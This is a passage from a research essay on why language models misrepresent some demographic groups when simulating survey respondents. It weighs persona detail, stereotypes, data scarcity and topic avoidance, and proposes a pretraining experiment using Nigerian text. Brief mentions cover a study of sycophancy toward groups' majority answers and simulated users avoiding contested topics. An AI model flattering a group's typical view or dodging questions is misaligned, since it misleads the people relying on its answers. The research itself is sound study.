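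If some groups are harder to predict because their members answer inconsistently, the gap between groups should disappear once researchers subtract each group's self-consistency, and group averages should be largely unaffected because random changes cancel out. When the model has rich personal data, the gaps by education and income in Park and colleagues' study do shrink to about the size of the gaps in people's own consistency. Inconsistency can't explain the errors about countries, though, since national averages from two halves of a survey sample are almost identical.

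If personas contain too little information, adding a persona should barely change accuracy, and a more detailed persona should help the worst-predicted groups most. In Park and colleagues' study, richer personal data more than halved the education gap, which is consistent with this. Personas with little information are also common in research. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 25 mentioned gender in the main text, 14 education and five economic status. Of the studies, 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

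Jian and colleagues added to personas the real answers that people in the same demographic group had given to three related survey questions. For most models, accuracy rose and varied less between countries. For GLM-4, the standard deviation between countries fell from 4.9% of average accuracy to 2.6%. This result is also consistent with the explanation that training data is scarce for some groups, because the prompt may have supplied facts that the data lacked.

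Another of their tests suggests that a model can have learned relevant information about a country that an English persona prompt doesn't bring out. Qwen2.5 72B had wrongly put all its probability on freedom when asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, but it put 79% on security when asked in Arabic. This was only one question, however, and Arabic prompts made the Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries.

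Exaggerated stereotypes can explain why adding a persona sometimes makes predictions worse, whereas a persona with too little information should do no harm. If models exaggerate stereotypes, simulated groups should also differ more than the real groups do. Both effects appeared when tuned models took on Black personas to rate offensive comments. Models also exaggerated the influence of political ideology on survey answers, and some predicted that older people are lonelier than younger people when the reverse was true.

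GLM-4 made Iraqis too similar to Americans, whereas a stereotype would normally make them too different. So there seem to be at least two kinds of error, and more training text might correct one while worsening the other. Training on more text about a group written by outsiders could strengthen a model's stereotypes of that group.

The remaining explanation is that developers train models to avoid contested topics. If so, errors should cluster on those topics, appear mainly after tuning, and include many refusals or noncommittal answers. GPT-4o's simulated users avoided abortion and Israel–Palestine in PRISM-X. But GPT-4o predicted people's rankings about as well in controversial conversations as in unguided ones, and the judges in *PERSONAJUDGE* chose "neutral" far less often than people did. Ceron and colleagues also found that base models had weaker political stances than tuned ones, although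 base models follow survey instructions poorly. Avoidance therefore seems to affect what simulated users bring up more than which answer a judge chooses.

### Experiments that come close

The most direct evidence on the effect of scarce training data comes from Jian and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 7B with versions that other developers had trained further on text in six languages (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Turkish). They gave all the models the same instruction tuning, then had them simulate people in 12 countries where those languages are spoken. The versions with further training were more accurate on average for all six languages.

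Extra Arabic text raised accuracy by only about 1.6% on average, with changes ranging from −1.2% in Jordan to +3.4% in Morocco. If accuracy started near 0.64, as Llama 2 7B's did in the main test, the average gain was about 0.01, or a tenth of the gap between that model's best- and worst-predicted countries.

The published results cover only the countries where each language is spoken. They don't show whether the Arabic-trained model also improved on a country like Germany, as it might if further training just made its answers less extreme. The experiment measured survey answers. It also added text by language rather than by country, which may be why the results for Jordan and Morocco differed so much.

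*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that training models directly on survey answers markedly improved accuracy for rural people, those aged 76 or over, the self-employed and people with low or middle incomes, and narrowed their gap with urban, college-educated and high-income people. Suitable data can therefore help such groups, but a lack of ordinary text may not have caused the original errors, because survey answers also teach a model the format of the task and how opinions are typically spread.

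A few examples may be enough for that kind of general correction. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used real survey answers to adjust models' predictions, and most of the improvement usually came from the first one to ten examples. With only five examples, some groups lost more accuracy than others, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

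*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote survey questions as chats and gave each group within a comparison the same number of training pairs per question, so no group had an advantage from more data. But every pair favoured the group's most common answer. A judge trained this way could become better at imitating typical members of a group and worse at imitating dissenters.

None of these studies changed the original pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later tuning. The same method could test whether adding text from a group of people helps models predict that group.

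### A decisive test

Olmo 3 would be a good model to start with because its pretraining text, tuning data and intermediate versions are public. The group studied could be Nigerians who write in English, which would avoid the need for translation.

Researchers would collect text from Nigerian forums, blogs and news sites, then pretrain copies of the model with this text as 0.1%, 0.5% or 2.5% of the training data. They would keep the total amount of text, the topics and the quality scores the same. Two more copies would be controls, one trained with extra text about Nigeria by foreign writers and the other with extra text by people in an unrelated country, such as Ireland.

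All the copies would go through the same tuning. In a separate experiment, the researchers would keep pretraining fixed and change only the share of Nigerians among the raters. Comparing the two experiments would show whether scarcity matters more in pretraining or in preference tuning.

Each copy would then predict which chatbot answers Nigerians and a comparison group preferred, both with and without a persona. Participants would judge some pairs twice, and how often they repeated their choices would set a ceiling on the agreement to expect from a model. If scarcity is the cause, agreement with Nigerians should rise as their share of the training text rises, and by more than agreement with the comparison group.

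Collecting the human choices for this test is affordable. Suppose changing the training data alters whether the judge is right on 12% of choices. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference between the two groups' improvements would take about 750 independent choices per group. If each person made 20 choices, with the same assumed correlation of 0.2 as for PRISM, the study would need about 180 people per group. Training would cost far more, especially since researchers would need to repeat some runs because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

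The controls would also help a developer choose a remedy. If foreign writing about Nigeria helped as much as writing by Nigerians, the model mainly lacked facts, which are easier to find. If Nigerian text improved predictions made without a persona, but naming Nigeria in the prompt still made predictions worse, the developer would also need to correct a stereotype.
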